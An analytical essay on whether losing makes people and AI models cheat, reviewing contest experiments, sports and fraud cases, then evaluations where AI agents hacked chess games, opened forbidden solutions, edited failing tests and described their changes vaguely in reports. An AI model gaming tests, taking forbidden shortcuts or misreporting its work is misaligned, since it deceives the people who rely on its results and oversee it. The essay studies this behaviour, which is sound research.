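Schwieren and Weichselbaumer (2007), in *Does competition enhance performance or cheating?*, asked 65 students in Barcelona to solve computer mazes for half an hour and write down how many they had finished. About half of them earned 30 cents a maze. The others competed in groups of six, where the winner earned €1.80 a maze and the other five got only the €3 that every participant received for turning up. The students could cheat by exaggerating their totals or using forbidden functions, such as one that solved the maze for them, and did not know that a program was recording their screens.

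Among students who solved fewer mazes than the median, 29% cheated when paid per maze and 59% cheated in the contest. Among the better students, 44% cheated when paid per maze and 25% in the contest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The weaker students also exaggerated more in the contest, by an average of 4.9 mazes compared with 1.9 when paid per maze. Women cheated more in the contest than when paid per maze, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for women solving fewer mazes.

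The groups were small, and the rise among weak players, from four cheats out of 14 to ten out of 17, is significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.046). The researchers measured ability by the number of mazes each student solved during the experiment, so some students may have solved few mazes because they were cheating. If the weak players cheated to win, it rarely worked, since only one student in the whole experiment won a contest by cheating. Schwieren and Weichselbaumer suggest that some were trying to avoid embarrassment.

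A later experiment, *Don't hate the player, hate the game* (Dutcher, Glätzle-Rützler and Ryvkin, 2016), dealt with several of these problems. It gave 196 university students five minutes to add sets of two-digit numbers and paid them 30 cents for each correct answer. The students did not learn until the time was up that they would mark their own work. The first round therefore measured each student's ability before cheating was an option, and then how much the student lied without a rival.

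In the second round, 50 of the students competed in pairs. Whoever reported more correct answers received 50 cents for each, and the other received 10 cents. Students who thought they were worse than average overstated their scores by 9.6 answers, while those who thought they were better overstated theirs by 0.9. Another 50 students stayed on the piece rate, where both groups lied by about one answer or less. In the contest, the weak students had solved about 16 problems and the strong ones about 22, but lying put the average weak student ahead, by about 25 reported answers to 23.

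These results count against the idea that weak students were simply less honest. In the first round, weak and strong students overall did not differ significantly in how much they lied. The weak students who later entered the contest had lied slightly more in that round than their stronger rivals (1.5 answers versus 0.1), but this gap was small compared with the one in the contest. Dutcher and colleagues also let the remaining 96 students choose between the contest and the piece rate. About 40% chose the contest, and students who had lied more in the first round were no more likely to choose it.

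Students who took more risk, by putting more money into a separate lottery, also lied more in the contest, but weak students still lied more than strong ones after the researchers allowed for this. Students in the contest also lied more if they thought that others were lying.

Experiments have produced conflicting results. Dutcher and colleagues report that Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2015) found little difference in lying between a contest and a piece rate, and found that people inclined to lie were more likely to choose the contest. Participants in that study worked on 20 number puzzles, only ten of which had a solution, and did not know in advance which ones. Dutcher and colleagues suspect that this frustrated people and made lying seem fair, which could have increased lying under both forms of payment.

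Neither the maze experiment nor the addition experiment penalized cheating, so strong players cannot have cheated less because they had more to lose if caught. The difference fits better with the guilt term in the formula. A strong player who would probably win anyway gains little by lying and may not think it worth the guilt, whereas a weak player gains a lot. The experiments support the prediction that people cheat more as their chance of winning honestly falls, but they don't show how people behave when they might be caught.

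Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether losing makes people break rules or whether the people who lose were already more likely to break them. Dutcher and colleagues cite a 2014 *Wall Street Journal* report that stockbrokers who had failed a basic exam more often also had more problems on their records, such as criminal charges and customer complaints. Struggling brokers may have been under more pressure to break the rules, or the same carelessness may have led to both the failures and the complaints.

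### What a loss does to the next contest

*The Effect of Losing and Winning on Cheating and Effort* (Necker and Paetzel, 2022) tested whether losing itself makes people cheat, using two rounds of contests with 379 people in Hamburg. In each round, participants competed in pairs. They had five minutes to find numbers that added up to ten in 20 small tables, and then reported their own scores. The higher score earned €7.50 and the lower €2.50. Nobody checked the answer sheets until after the experiment, and lying carried no penalty.

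Some participants met a random opponent in the second round. For the rest, the researchers matched winners with winners and losers with losers. The table shows the average number of unearned points participants claimed.

| First-round result | Second-round opponent | False points, round 1 | False points, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won | Random | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Won | Another winner | 2.9 | 2.5 |
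| Lost | Random | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Lost | Another loser | 1.1 | 2.4 |

Losers cheated much more after losing the first round, but their cheating rose only to about the winners' level. They had lost partly because they cheated less than the winners in that round, so someone who looks only at the change between rounds could mistake an ordinary drift towards the average for an effect of losing.

Necker and Paetzel dealt with this by comparing people who had behaved the same way in the first round. Whether these people won or lost depended on the opponent they happened to draw. In this comparison, losing added about 1.8 false points in the second round and did not change the number of problems people really solved.

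Having nothing to lose cannot explain this result. Everyone started the second round level and competed for the same prizes, so a loser's prospects were no worse than before. Losers who faced other losers should have had an easier contest. They increased their cheating by less than losers with random opponents did (1.4 points against 1.9), as the formula predicts. But the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06), and it shrank when the researchers controlled for personal characteristics. The test was also weak, because participants did not expect the two kinds of opponent to behave very differently.

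Necker and Paetzel think that people cheated to catch up with a goal they had in mind. In support, they found that people who won the first round and lost the second were more satisfied with their loss than other losers. They also cite Garbarino, Slonim and Villeval (2019), who found that people cheat more to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

Earlier studies of winners and losers disagree. Necker and Paetzel describe an experiment by Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) in which people learned their rank over ten rounds and could pay to inflate their results. Lower-ranked people were more likely to do so, even though their pay did not depend on rank. But Schurr and Ritov (2016) found that winners were more likely to cheat in a later, unrelated task, apparently because winning made them feel entitled. The results may conflict because many winners in Hamburg had cheated to win, and people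 may feel entitled only after an honest victory.

In an experiment by Villeval and co-workers, some participants saw their opponent's reports during the task, so they could tell whether they were behind. Seeing these reports increased cheating when each person was paid separately, but not when they were competing.

### Does the penalty gap change behaviour?

Evans, Gilpatric and colleagues (2006), in *Managerial incentives for compliance with environmental information disclosure programs*, tested the penalty gap directly. They put 96 students at the University of Tennessee into groups of three, which changed after every round. Each student chose between a random score from 15 to 45 and one from 22 to 52, and the highest score won. Choosing the higher range counted as cheating, although the instructions did not use the word so that guilt would not affect the results. If an audit took place,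 it exposed every cheat in the group.

The winner received 19 laboratory dollars and an honest loser received 7. A caught cheat received 7 in some sessions, the same as an honest loser, and 2 in others. The lower payment left a caught cheat 5 dollars worse off than an honest loser, which is 5/12 of the difference between winning and losing, or a gap of about 0.42 on the scale used here. A student had a one-in-three chance of winning if everyone was honest and a 56% chance as the only cheat. Deterring all cheating should therefore have required a detection probability of about 41% when a caught cheat received 7 and 23% when a caught cheat received 2.

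| Chance of an audit | Payoff when caught | Students | Predicted cheating | Observed cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 15 | 100% | 74% |
| 20% | 7 | 18 | 76% | 63% |
| 32% | 7 | 18 | 29% | 42% |
| 50% | 7 | 15 | 0% | 46% |
| 20% | 2 | 18 | 27% | 53% |
| 30% | 2 | 12 | 0% | 54% |

When the chance of an audit was 20%, the lower payoff for being caught should have cut cheating by about 49 percentage points, but the actual drop was 10 points and not statistically significant. When the chance was around 30%, students who faced this extra penalty cheated slightly more than those who did not, though this difference was also not statistically significant. Raising the chance of an audit from 20% to 32% had a clearer effect, reducing cheating from 63% to 42% (p = 0.036).

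Stowe and Gilpatric cite the published version of this experiment as evidence that contestants respond more to the probability of an audit than to the size of the penalty. The figures tend to support this. For someone cheating alone, the penalty lowered the expected payoff by 1 laboratory dollar and the extra audits lowered it by about 0.8, yet the audits reduced cheating by twice as much. One reason may be that audits also reward honesty. If a student's rivals are cheating, an audit removes them and leaves the honest student with the prize, whereas a bigger penalty doesn't benefit students who haven't cheated.

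But with only 18 students in a group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the penalty, and the researchers did not test whether the two effects differed from each other. Audits didn't work especially well either, since students cheated about as often when the chance of an audit was 50% as when it was 32%. After an audit, students were about 18 percentage points more likely to cheat in the next round. They seem to have thought a second audit in a row was less likely, but the chance was the same every round.

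All the students in Tennessee started level, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who are behind behave differently. The same is true of the team experiment in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*, but getting caught cost some of its participants nothing. In each team, a contestant and a manager both said whether they wanted to cheat, and the computer picked one of the two answers. Audits caught a quarter of the cheating. In some sessions the contestant paid the whole fine, so the manager could share in the gains from cheating without any risk.

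Managers in this position chose to cheat 80% of the time. When they had to pay a third of the fine, the rate fell to 62% with a fine of 55 units and 56% with a fine of 65. Cheating earned a manager 5 units before any fine. The manager's share of the fine cost 4.6 units on average with the smaller fine and 5.4 with the larger, so a manager who cared only about money would have cheated under the smaller fine but not the larger. Managers behaved much the same under both, which suggests that having something to lose mattered far more to them than whether the loss made cheating unprofitable.

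These results are good evidence that people will cheat when they have nothing to lose, and that even a modest penalty makes some of them stop, but they only weakly support the exact thresholds in the formula. Managers who risked nothing still chose to stay honest one time in five, and contestants who paid the whole fine cheated more than 40% of the time, although the theory predicted they never would.

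Workers also vary in how they respond to expected penalties. Stowe and Gilpatric describe a natural experiment by Nagin and colleagues (2002) on telephone fundraisers who were paid for each success and could cheat by claiming false ones. A significant share of the fundraisers, but not all, responded to the expected penalty. Under this piece rate, even the slow fundraisers had earnings at stake.

### Luis Suárez's handball

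The World Cup quarter-final between Uruguay and Ghana on 2 July 2010 was level at 1–1 in the last moments of extra time. A Ghanaian header was going into the goal when Luis Suárez, a Uruguayan forward standing on the line, blocked it with his hands. The referee sent him off and gave Ghana a penalty kick, which Asamoah Gyan hit against the crossbar. Uruguay then won the penalty shoot-out.

Nobody could have missed the foul, so d was 1. Suárez's team still gained, because the punishment left them better off than the goal would have. If the header had gone in, Uruguay would have had almost no time to equalise, so q was close to zero. Professionals score roughly three-quarters of their penalties, and a shoot-out is close to an even contest, so the handball gave Uruguay about a one-in-eight chance of going through (0.25 × 0.5). The caught payoff was about 0.12 and the losing payoff 0, so the penalty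 gap was negative and no amount of refereeing could have deterred the foul.

Suárez also missed the semi-final, which Uruguay lost to the Netherlands. That was a real punishment, but without the handball Uruguay would almost certainly not have reached the semi-final.

The same foul makes much less sense early in a match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team which concedes in the tenth minute still has a 30% chance of going through. If a defender handles the ball instead, the team plays on with ten men and has a 10% chance if the penalty is scored and a 30% chance if it is not. If three in four penalties are scored, the handball lowers the team's chance from 30% to 15%. The written punishment is the same as it is late in the match, but the early foul does more harm to the team's chances because the team still had time to recover from conceding.

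Football could close the gap by letting the referee award the goal. Rugby union referees already award a penalty try when foul play prevents a try that would probably have been scored. The offending team would then gain nothing from the foul, and the suspension would leave it worse off. Referees would have to be confident that the ball was going in, which was easy to judge in this case but often is not.

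Suárez had a fraction of a second to react, so the case shows what the rules rewarded, not what he calculated. Evidence from many matches better shows how players respond to incentives, but most of it concerns the size of the prize. Dutcher and colleagues cite Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005), who found that Spanish football teams sabotaged their opponents more when winning became more valuable, and Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012), who found a similar result in judo. Neither finding shows that the losing side is the one that breaks the rules.

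Sumo comes closer, because it has a sharp threshold. A wrestler who wins at least eight of the 15 bouts in a tournament generally rises in the rankings, and one who wins seven generally falls. Duggan and Levitt (2002) found that wrestlers who needed one more win on the last day won suspiciously often. Stowe and Gilpatric explain that their opponents lost on purpose in return for a later favour. The wrestlers who benefited were close to success, not hopelessly behind. A wrestler with three wins has little to lose by cheating, but one thrown bout would not get him to eight, so both c and q in the formula are low for him.

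### Managers who expect to lose their jobs

*Vicarious Liability for Fraud on Securities Markets* (Arlen and Carney, 1992) applies similar reasoning to company managers who mislead investors. A manager with a secure job has a salary and a reputation to protect, and gains little from a false statement that will probably be exposed. If the company is failing and the manager already expects to be dismissed, the threat of dismissal no longer deters, and hiding the bad news might give the company enough time to recover. The fraud cases Arlen and Carney examined largely fitted this pattern. They concluded that making the company pay would do little to deter such managers, who would probably have left by the time it paid.

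Court cases are a biased sample, however. Fraud at a company that recovers may never come to light, and investors are more likely to sue after a collapse. Even if all managers were equally dishonest, the ones in court would tend to come from failing firms.

Later research partly supports Arlen and Carney. Dechow, Ge, Larson and Sloan (2011), in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements*, studied companies that American regulators had accused of misstating their accounts. The companies' performance was getting worse at the time of the misstatements, as Arlen and Carney would expect. But their shares had previously done unusually well, which suggests that many managers were defending a high valuation and still had a great deal to lose.

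Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive overconfidence and the slippery slope to financial misreporting*, examined 49 such companies. In about three-quarters of them, the first misstatement seemed to come from excessive optimism and was not clearly deliberate. When the hoped-for results failed to arrive, the managers had to admit the error or start lying to cover it. On this account, overconfident people first put themselves in a losing position, and then lie because they have little left to lose. A study that records only the final fraud cannot separate this selection of overconfident people from the effect of desperation.

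The penalties managers actually face suggest how much worse it is for them to be caught cheating than to fail. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, traced 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible for financial misrepresentation. Of these, 93% lost their jobs and 28% faced criminal charges. Losing the job is a heavy punishment for a manager who would otherwise have kept it, but adds little for one who was about to lose it anyway. For that manager, prison, fines, bans from the industry and disgrace have to make being caught worse than failing.

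### Leaders who cannot afford a small defeat

A leader who is losing a war can face the same choice between accepting a loss and gambling, even though war has no referee. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans argued that the decision depends on what happens to leaders after different kinds of defeat. Democratic leaders may lose office after a defeat, but they rarely face prison or death. Dictators can often hold on by force after a moderate defeat. Leaders of regimes in between, which repress their opponents but not thoroughly, risk exile, prison or death after even a moderate defeat, and a disastrous one can hardly bring them anything worse.

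Such a leader has no personal reason to settle for moderate terms, and may prefer a risky strategy that offers a small chance of victory. Goemans's main example is Germany in the First World War. Its leaders feared that a disappointing peace would bring revolution, and in 1917 they turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, although they knew it was likely to bring the United States into the war. In Sima Qian's story, the conscripts at Great Marsh had the same incentives, though they were at the bottom of the hierarchy.

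The German case also fits the other explanations. By 1917 the country had suffered enormous losses, which could have made its leaders more willing to gamble, regardless of what they expected to happen to them personally. People who rise to the top of a half-repressive regime may be more willing than others to take risks. Goemans also compared many wars, but nobody can assign regimes to countries at random, so the comparison can't fully rule out these explanations.

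Later work on how wars begin shows that insecurity alone does not make leaders reckless. In *Peace through Insecurity*, Chiozza and Goemans (2003) found that leaders became less likely to start an international crisis as their risk of losing office rose. In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), they separated leaders who risked an ordinary removal, such as losing an election, from those who risked a coup or a revolt, and found that the danger of a violent removal made leaders more likely to start a conflict. This pattern fits an explanation based on payoffs better than one based on a general taste for risk among leaders in trouble, because a leader who can retire safely still has something to lose.

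## How AI models behave when honest success is unlikely

Researchers can give an AI model the same task hundreds of times and control its difficulty, so the deterrence formula is easier to test on models than on people. If models weigh payoffs according to the formula, they should cheat more as their chance of succeeding honestly falls. Threatening to give them a failing result for cheating should also have little effect on tasks they would fail anyway.

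In most of these tests the models work as agents, which can open files, run commands and sometimes search the web. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, counts it as cheating when a model takes a forbidden or out-of-scope action as a shortcut to its goal, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Frontier model evaluations show they cheat* (2026). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that the institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. AISI gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks with clear rules. All five tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

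A cheating rate doesn't show why a model cheats. A model may be weighing payoffs, repeating a habit it picked up in training, or misreading its instructions. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the task's difficulty, the penalty or the wording of the rules and measure how the rate changes.

### Games that the models could not win

In 2025, Palisade Research told several models to win at chess against a powerful engine. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of runs, according to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026). Older chat models such as GPT-4o hacked it only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. Being told this lowers a model's estimate of its chance of winning honestly, so the chat models behaved roughly as the formula predicts.

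Critics objected that the prompt left the rules unclear, since it told the model to win rather than to play and invited it to look around the computer first. A person given those instructions might reasonably conclude that the task was not ordinary chess. Defenders replied that such studies are about ambiguous tasks, since a system can exploit the wording of a goal only if the wording leaves room for it. They also noted that Palisade had openly said it told the models to win. Both sides have a point, but the objection matters a good deal for deterrence, because the risk of punishment can't deter a model from an act it doesn't recognize as forbidden.

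In *CHEATBENCH*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar objection on a newer chess evaluation by Valentine. The model plays a strong engine without being told what its opponent is, and can cheat by asking a second engine for help. Valentine told the model that the aim was to measure whether it could beat the best chess algorithms. Phan and colleagues changed only that sentence, so that the stated aim was to measure the model's chess ability with other players. In twenty games with each prompt, cheating fell from 90% to 15% for GPT-6 Astra and from 30% to 0% for Claude Fable 5.1.

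The opponent was equally strong under both prompts, so the models' actual chance of winning honestly did not change. Their estimate of that chance may have changed, because "other players" sound easier to beat than the best algorithms. Phan and colleagues prefer the explanation that an obviously impossible assignment makes it unclear what the user wants. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. But if one sentence can move the rate from 90% to 15%, the original figure is weak evidence of how willing the model is to break a rule it understands.

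A hopeless position does not always make a model cheat. In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) described a lost game of tic-tac-toe to three models (o1, o3-mini and r1) and asked what they would do next. The opponent could win on either of two lines, and the model could block only one. The description also mentioned files containing the board and the rules, which the model could offer to edit. The game existed only as text, so the study recorded stated intentions rather than actions.

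None of the models offered to edit a file when they had no system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task). They offered to do so about 2% of the time when the system prompt simply told them to win, 42% when it said they would do anything to succeed, and 77% when it said they always found a creative way to win. When it told them never to consider a losing move, they chose to leave the game in more than half of the runs. Their chance of winning honestly was close to zero throughout, so it can't explain the differences between prompts.

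### Raising the difficulty

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, varied the difficulty directly by having five models from different companies play three puzzles at five levels each. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the easiest level allowed six guesses and the hardest allowed two. The Tower of Hanoi grew from three discs to seven, and they scrambled a sliding-tile puzzle with between five and 50 random moves. Each model played each puzzle ten times at each level.

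The models could also look through a set of files where the researchers had hidden the solution. The researchers had also planted a bug in the game's code, and their software recorded whenever a model read the solution or used the bug. For most models and puzzles, cheating increased steadily with difficulty. Harder games can last longer, giving a model more time to stumble on a shortcut, which might explain part of the increase in the Tower of Hanoi. It is a poor explanation for Wordle, where harder games allowed fewer guesses.

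This is the clearest evidence that models cheat more as honest success becomes less likely. It doesn't show that the risk of losing an honest win deters them, because the researchers did not punish cheating. An agent that cared only about winning would have cheated at every level where a shortcut improved its chances. The increase makes more sense if cheating has some drawback for the agent, such as the effort of searching or a trained reluctance to break rules. Suppose that cheating guarantees a win but has a drawback equal to 0.3 of the value of winning. The agent would then cheat only when its chance of winning honestly was below 0.7. The experiments with people who marked their own work had a similar pattern.

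Roth and colleagues also varied how hard the Wordle solution was to find, from giving its location in the prompt to encrypting it and hiding it among many other files. Cheating fell as the search became harder. The extra effort may have made the model less likely to cheat, but the result fits equally well with a model that would have cheated but never found the file.

Threats made surprisingly little difference to the cheating rate. One set of prompts included rewards for winning and punishment for losing, and another added a threat to replace the models with a different one if they failed. The Claude and Gemini models cheated less under the heavier threats. Because the threats punished losing rather than cheating, they did not create a penalty gap and, if anything, did the reverse by making an honest loss worse.

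An agent that cares only about winning should ignore such a threat, because it already chooses whichever option is more likely to win. An agent with a fixed reluctance to cheat should cheat more. In the example above, doubling the difference between winning and losing would make cheating worthwhile whenever the chance of winning honestly is below 0.85, instead of 0.7. The small response counts against the idea that models weigh the stakes against their reluctance to cheat, unless the models did not believe the threats.

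Descriptions of the opponent had little effect on cheating either. In two-player games, Roth and colleagues told some models that they faced a very weak opponent and others that they faced a very capable one. A strong opponent should lower the chance of winning honestly and so encourage cheating, but for most models the difference was smaller than one standard error. The descriptions may have been unconvincing, because the real opponent was always another copy of the same model.

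### Impossible tasks and winnable games

CheatBench covers a much wider range of work. Phan and colleagues tested nine agents in ten categories, including mathematical research, creative writing, protein design and board games. Most tasks made it clear that the user wanted the agent's own work, for example by presenting the task as a job interview, but also contained a clue leading to a shortcut. The agents could explore their surroundings freely, and finding the clue did not count as cheating. One category instead measured how far a model shifted its forecasts towards the user's opinion.

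| Agent | Overall cheating rate | Board games | Creative writing | Mathematical research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 50% | 0% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 2% | 5% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 25% | 35% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 34% | 80% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 82% | 100% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 0% | 100% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
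| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Agents could not succeed honestly at several of these tasks. The writing task required a piece that matched or beat another candidate's, but the automatic grader accepted only near-copies of the other text. A jigsaw task rejected the correct number of pieces. In a drawing contest, every entry came last, so reading the hidden judging criteria could not help, yet three of the nine agents read them in every run. Phan and colleagues tried to make success look possible, so the agents could learn their real chances only through repeated rejection.

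In the mathematics tasks, agents had to prove open conjectures and could open what looked like another author's finished proof, although this was forbidden. Even Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated least overall, opened it in 62% of runs. This fits the prediction that agents cheat more when honest success is unlikely, but the task categories differ in many other ways, and Opus 5.5 never cheated on the writing task, which was just as hopeless.

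In the board games, the agents started from chess or Go positions that a good enough player would win. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to 100% for Grok 4.7. The formula implies that a leader has less to gain by cheating, but Grok's rate may still fit it because a player can struggle to win from a winning position. The chess positions were hard puzzles against a strong engine, and the opponent resigned only when its position was hopeless. There was also no penalty for cheating, so even an agent with a good chance of winning could improve it without risk. Identifying which agents were trailing would require knowing how often each would have won honestly.

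Phan and colleagues also describe a run in which the agent became less likely to succeed as it worked. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein that would bind to a target, so that a manager could judge its ability. The checking program accepted only a few planted answers and rejected seven of the agent's attempts. The agent then looked for a colleague's submitted designs. When it found them, it wrote that using them would misrepresent its abilities and that it should not look at them, but it opened the file in its next action.

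A falling chance of honest success could explain why the agent started looking for the file, but not why it opened the file just after deciding against it. The case isn't typical even of this model, which cheated in a quarter of its protein-design runs. Kouremetis and colleagues found a similar case with Qwen 3.6 Plus, which said it should not read a published solution to a security puzzle and then read it after about 80 more messages of failed attempts. Across their whole experiment, though, cheating could begin at any stage. When models had no instruction against cheating, the median case began 42% of the way through the session, which means many models cheated before they had run out of ideas.

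### Threatening cheats with automatic failure

*Every Model Cheats* comes closest to testing whether a threat of mere failure deters. Kouremetis and colleagues gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity puzzles, each of which required the model to break into a practice system and recover a hidden piece of text. The models could search the web, where people had published solutions, and could also look for the answer in the files of the test system itself. Each model attempted every puzzle under three different prompts:

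- The baseline prompt did not mention cheating.
- The standard prompt told models to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to look up the answer or read it from the test system.
- The severe prompt said that the evaluation was monitored, listed the banned acts in more detail, and promised automatic failure to any model that committed one, even if its answer was correct.

The researchers counted attempts to cheat whether or not they worked, using an AI judge, a program that searched for suspicious commands, and human review. Models attempted to cheat in 33.0% of runs with the baseline prompt, 18.6% with the standard prompt and 8.5% with the severe one. The share of puzzles they solved honestly rose from 26% with the baseline prompt to 36% with the standard prompt and 34% with the severe one, so the models had sometimes cheated on puzzles they could have solved.

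Automatic failure for being caught cheating is the same result as not solving the puzzle, so the penalty gap is zero. By the deterrence formula, the threat of automatic failure should therefore work much better on puzzles that models can often solve.

On three of the puzzles, only one run in 195 produced an honest solution. As a rough check, the table compares attempts to cheat on those three with attempts on the other twenty. It leaves out one model's standard-prompt results because the model ended most of those runs almost immediately.

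| Prompt | Three hardest puzzles | Other twenty puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77% | 26% |
| Standard | 57% | 13% |
| Severe | 24% | 6% |

Each row fits the prediction that models cheat more when they are unlikely to succeed honestly. Part of this pattern is automatic, since a run with any cheating can't count as an honest solution. But the three puzzles really were hard. With the severe prompt, models solved none of them in the 50 runs where they didn't cheat.

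The effect of the threat fits this explanation less well. Compared with the standard prompt, the severe prompt reduced cheating by 58% on the three hardest puzzles and by 52% on the others. If models had been weighing the risk of losing an honest win, the reduction should have been much smaller on the hardest puzzles, where they had almost no chance of winning honestly.

A model that weighs payoffs could still behave this way if it took the threat literally. The prompt said that a banned act would bring automatic failure. If detection is certain, cheating can't succeed, so even a slight reluctance to cheat is enough to keep a model honest when it has no honest chance of success. Obedience is a simpler explanation, because the standard prompt had already cut cheating attempts by almost half without mentioning any penalty.

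The experiment can't show how much the threat itself reduced cheating, because the severe prompt also announced monitoring and spelled out the banned acts. Either change could have reduced cheating without any threat. To isolate the threat, researchers would need two prompts that differ only in the stated penalty. They would also need a third that threatened something worse than failure. No prompt in this experiment did, so the experiment didn't test a positive penalty gap.

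Models also responded very differently to the prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted to cheat on 65% of the puzzles with the baseline prompt, 9% with the standard one and none with the severe one. Qwen3 Coder Next stayed at 17% with all three. Each model attempted each puzzle only once per prompt, and Kouremetis and colleagues warn that differences of up to four puzzles may be due to chance. The prompts also changed how models cheated. Runs in which models looked up solutions online fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which they searched the test system for the answer rose from 15 to 20. Seven models searched the test system only under the severe prompt, which forbade it.

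### Instructions without a threat

If obedience explains much of that reduction, instructions should reduce cheating even when they carry no penalty. Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to the prompts in CheatBench. The average cheating score fell from 47% to 3% for GPT-6 Astra, from 46% to 13% for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 37% to 17% for Muse Spark 1.3. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell only from 75% to 59%, and asking it to do its own work raised its score slightly, from 75% to 80%.

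An earlier benchmark, *ImpossibleBench* (2025), found an even larger effect. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini altered programming tasks so that a model could pass the tests only by violating the written requirements. Kouremetis and colleagues report that stricter instructions reduced cheating on these tasks from more than 85% to as little as 1%. The stricter wording therefore led models to give up their only chance of passing.

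Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, used the same idea to test theories from criminology. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. They instructed the models to follow the specification and not to touch the tests, and told them that the task would count as accepted when all tests passed. The researchers counted a model as cheating if it edited the tests or changed its program to satisfy the faulty test.

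In 240 combined runs, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated and almost always reported the faulty test. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Ozer and Nti later added Gemini 3.6 Flash, which cheated in every run, and Kimi K3, which cheated in 69%. No model could pass all five tests honestly, so payoffs can't explain why cheating rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

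Models' statements about cheating poorly predicted their behavior. In a separate part of the study, Ozer and Nti gave each model 200 written dilemmas about taking shortcuts at work. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 always chose the honest option.

Some versions of the programming tasks told the models that they had repeatedly failed and been criticized, while others threatened them with shutdown. Among the three models in the original group that cheated, the failure messages raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while the shutdown threat left it almost unchanged at 67%. The planned analysis combined both kinds of pressure and found no significant effect after correction for multiple tests, so the increase after failure messages needs to be confirmed in a new experiment. That increase fits the formula only if the messages lowered the models' estimates of their chances of passing honestly. The models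 may also have interpreted the criticism as a sign that whoever set the task wanted the tests to pass by any means. Similar shutdown threats in the puzzle experiment by Roth and colleagues had equally little effect.

Ozer and Nti then added two sentences telling the models that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 runs. Before the change, five of them had cheated in 88% of their matching runs.

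Most likely, the models had not known which instruction took priority and followed the new one when they received it. But the new instruction also changed the payoffs, because an agent that could not pass every test could now submit an honest report and have it accepted. This worked somewhat like a consolation prize, which makes honest failure better than being caught cheating. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing each change alone, either stating which instruction takes priority or promising to accept an honest report.

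### Being watched and owning up

In half of the original runs, Ozer and Nti also told the models that a human auditor would review every change they made to a file. The planned analysis again found no significant effect after correction, but the models differed sharply. Kimi K3 cheated in 95% of runs without the notice and 43% with it, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97% without it and 75% with it. The rates for DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini barely changed.

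The notice made detection more likely but added no penalty for it. An agent should ignore it if it has no chance of succeeding honestly and being caught is no worse than losing. DeepSeek and Qwen did ignore it, though they had evidently registered it. In runs where they cheated, DeepSeek's reasoning mentioned possible detection 53% of the time with the notice and 18% without it, and Qwen's did so 62% and 17% of the time. Kimi and GPT-5.6 had just as little to lose, so their restraint needs another explanation. The notice may have reminded them of the rules, or they may have assumed that a bad review would have consequences.

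In a looser comparison from CheatBench, agents cheated in 75% of runs where they wrote that someone might be testing their honesty, and in 62% of runs where they voiced no suspicion. This doesn't show that suspicion encourages cheating, because an agent normally has to find the bait before it can suspect a trap, and an agent that never finds the bait has fewer opportunities to cheat.

An agent that loses nothing more by lying also has reason to hide what it has done. Ozer and Nti examined 467 runs in which models had cheated. In 97% of them, the model recognised in its reasoning that the test contradicted the specification, but only 30% of the final reports explained this clearly. Many of the others described the change in neutral technical terms, for example as a "compatibility value". Gemini 3.6 Flash never explained the problem clearly in 120 runs. When AISI asked models about their cheating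 after its own tests, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

Kimi K3 is the exception. In 84% of the runs in which it cheated, it clearly explained the conflict and asked for someone to correct the test. An agent trying to get away with cheating would not do that. Kimi seems to have assumed that the user wanted the tests to pass, and its behaviour looks more like a poor reading of conflicting instructions than an attempt to deceive.

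### Calculation, habit and obedience

The LessWrong essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes reflexes that rewards have instilled in a model from the flexible pursuit of reward. When circumstances change, a model with a reflex keeps doing what used to be rewarded, while a model that pursues reward adapts its behaviour. According to the essay, the misbehaviour people commonly report in current models looks more like reflex.

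The evidence that models calculate when to cheat comes mostly from how their cheating varies with difficulty. The models in the puzzle experiment cheated more when puzzles were hard and less when the shortcut was hard to find, and the models in *Every Model Cheats* cheated most on the puzzles they could not solve. An agent that wants to succeed could sensibly adjust in these ways without thinking about punishment. A model could also have learned a simple habit of looking for another way whenever its first attempts fail.

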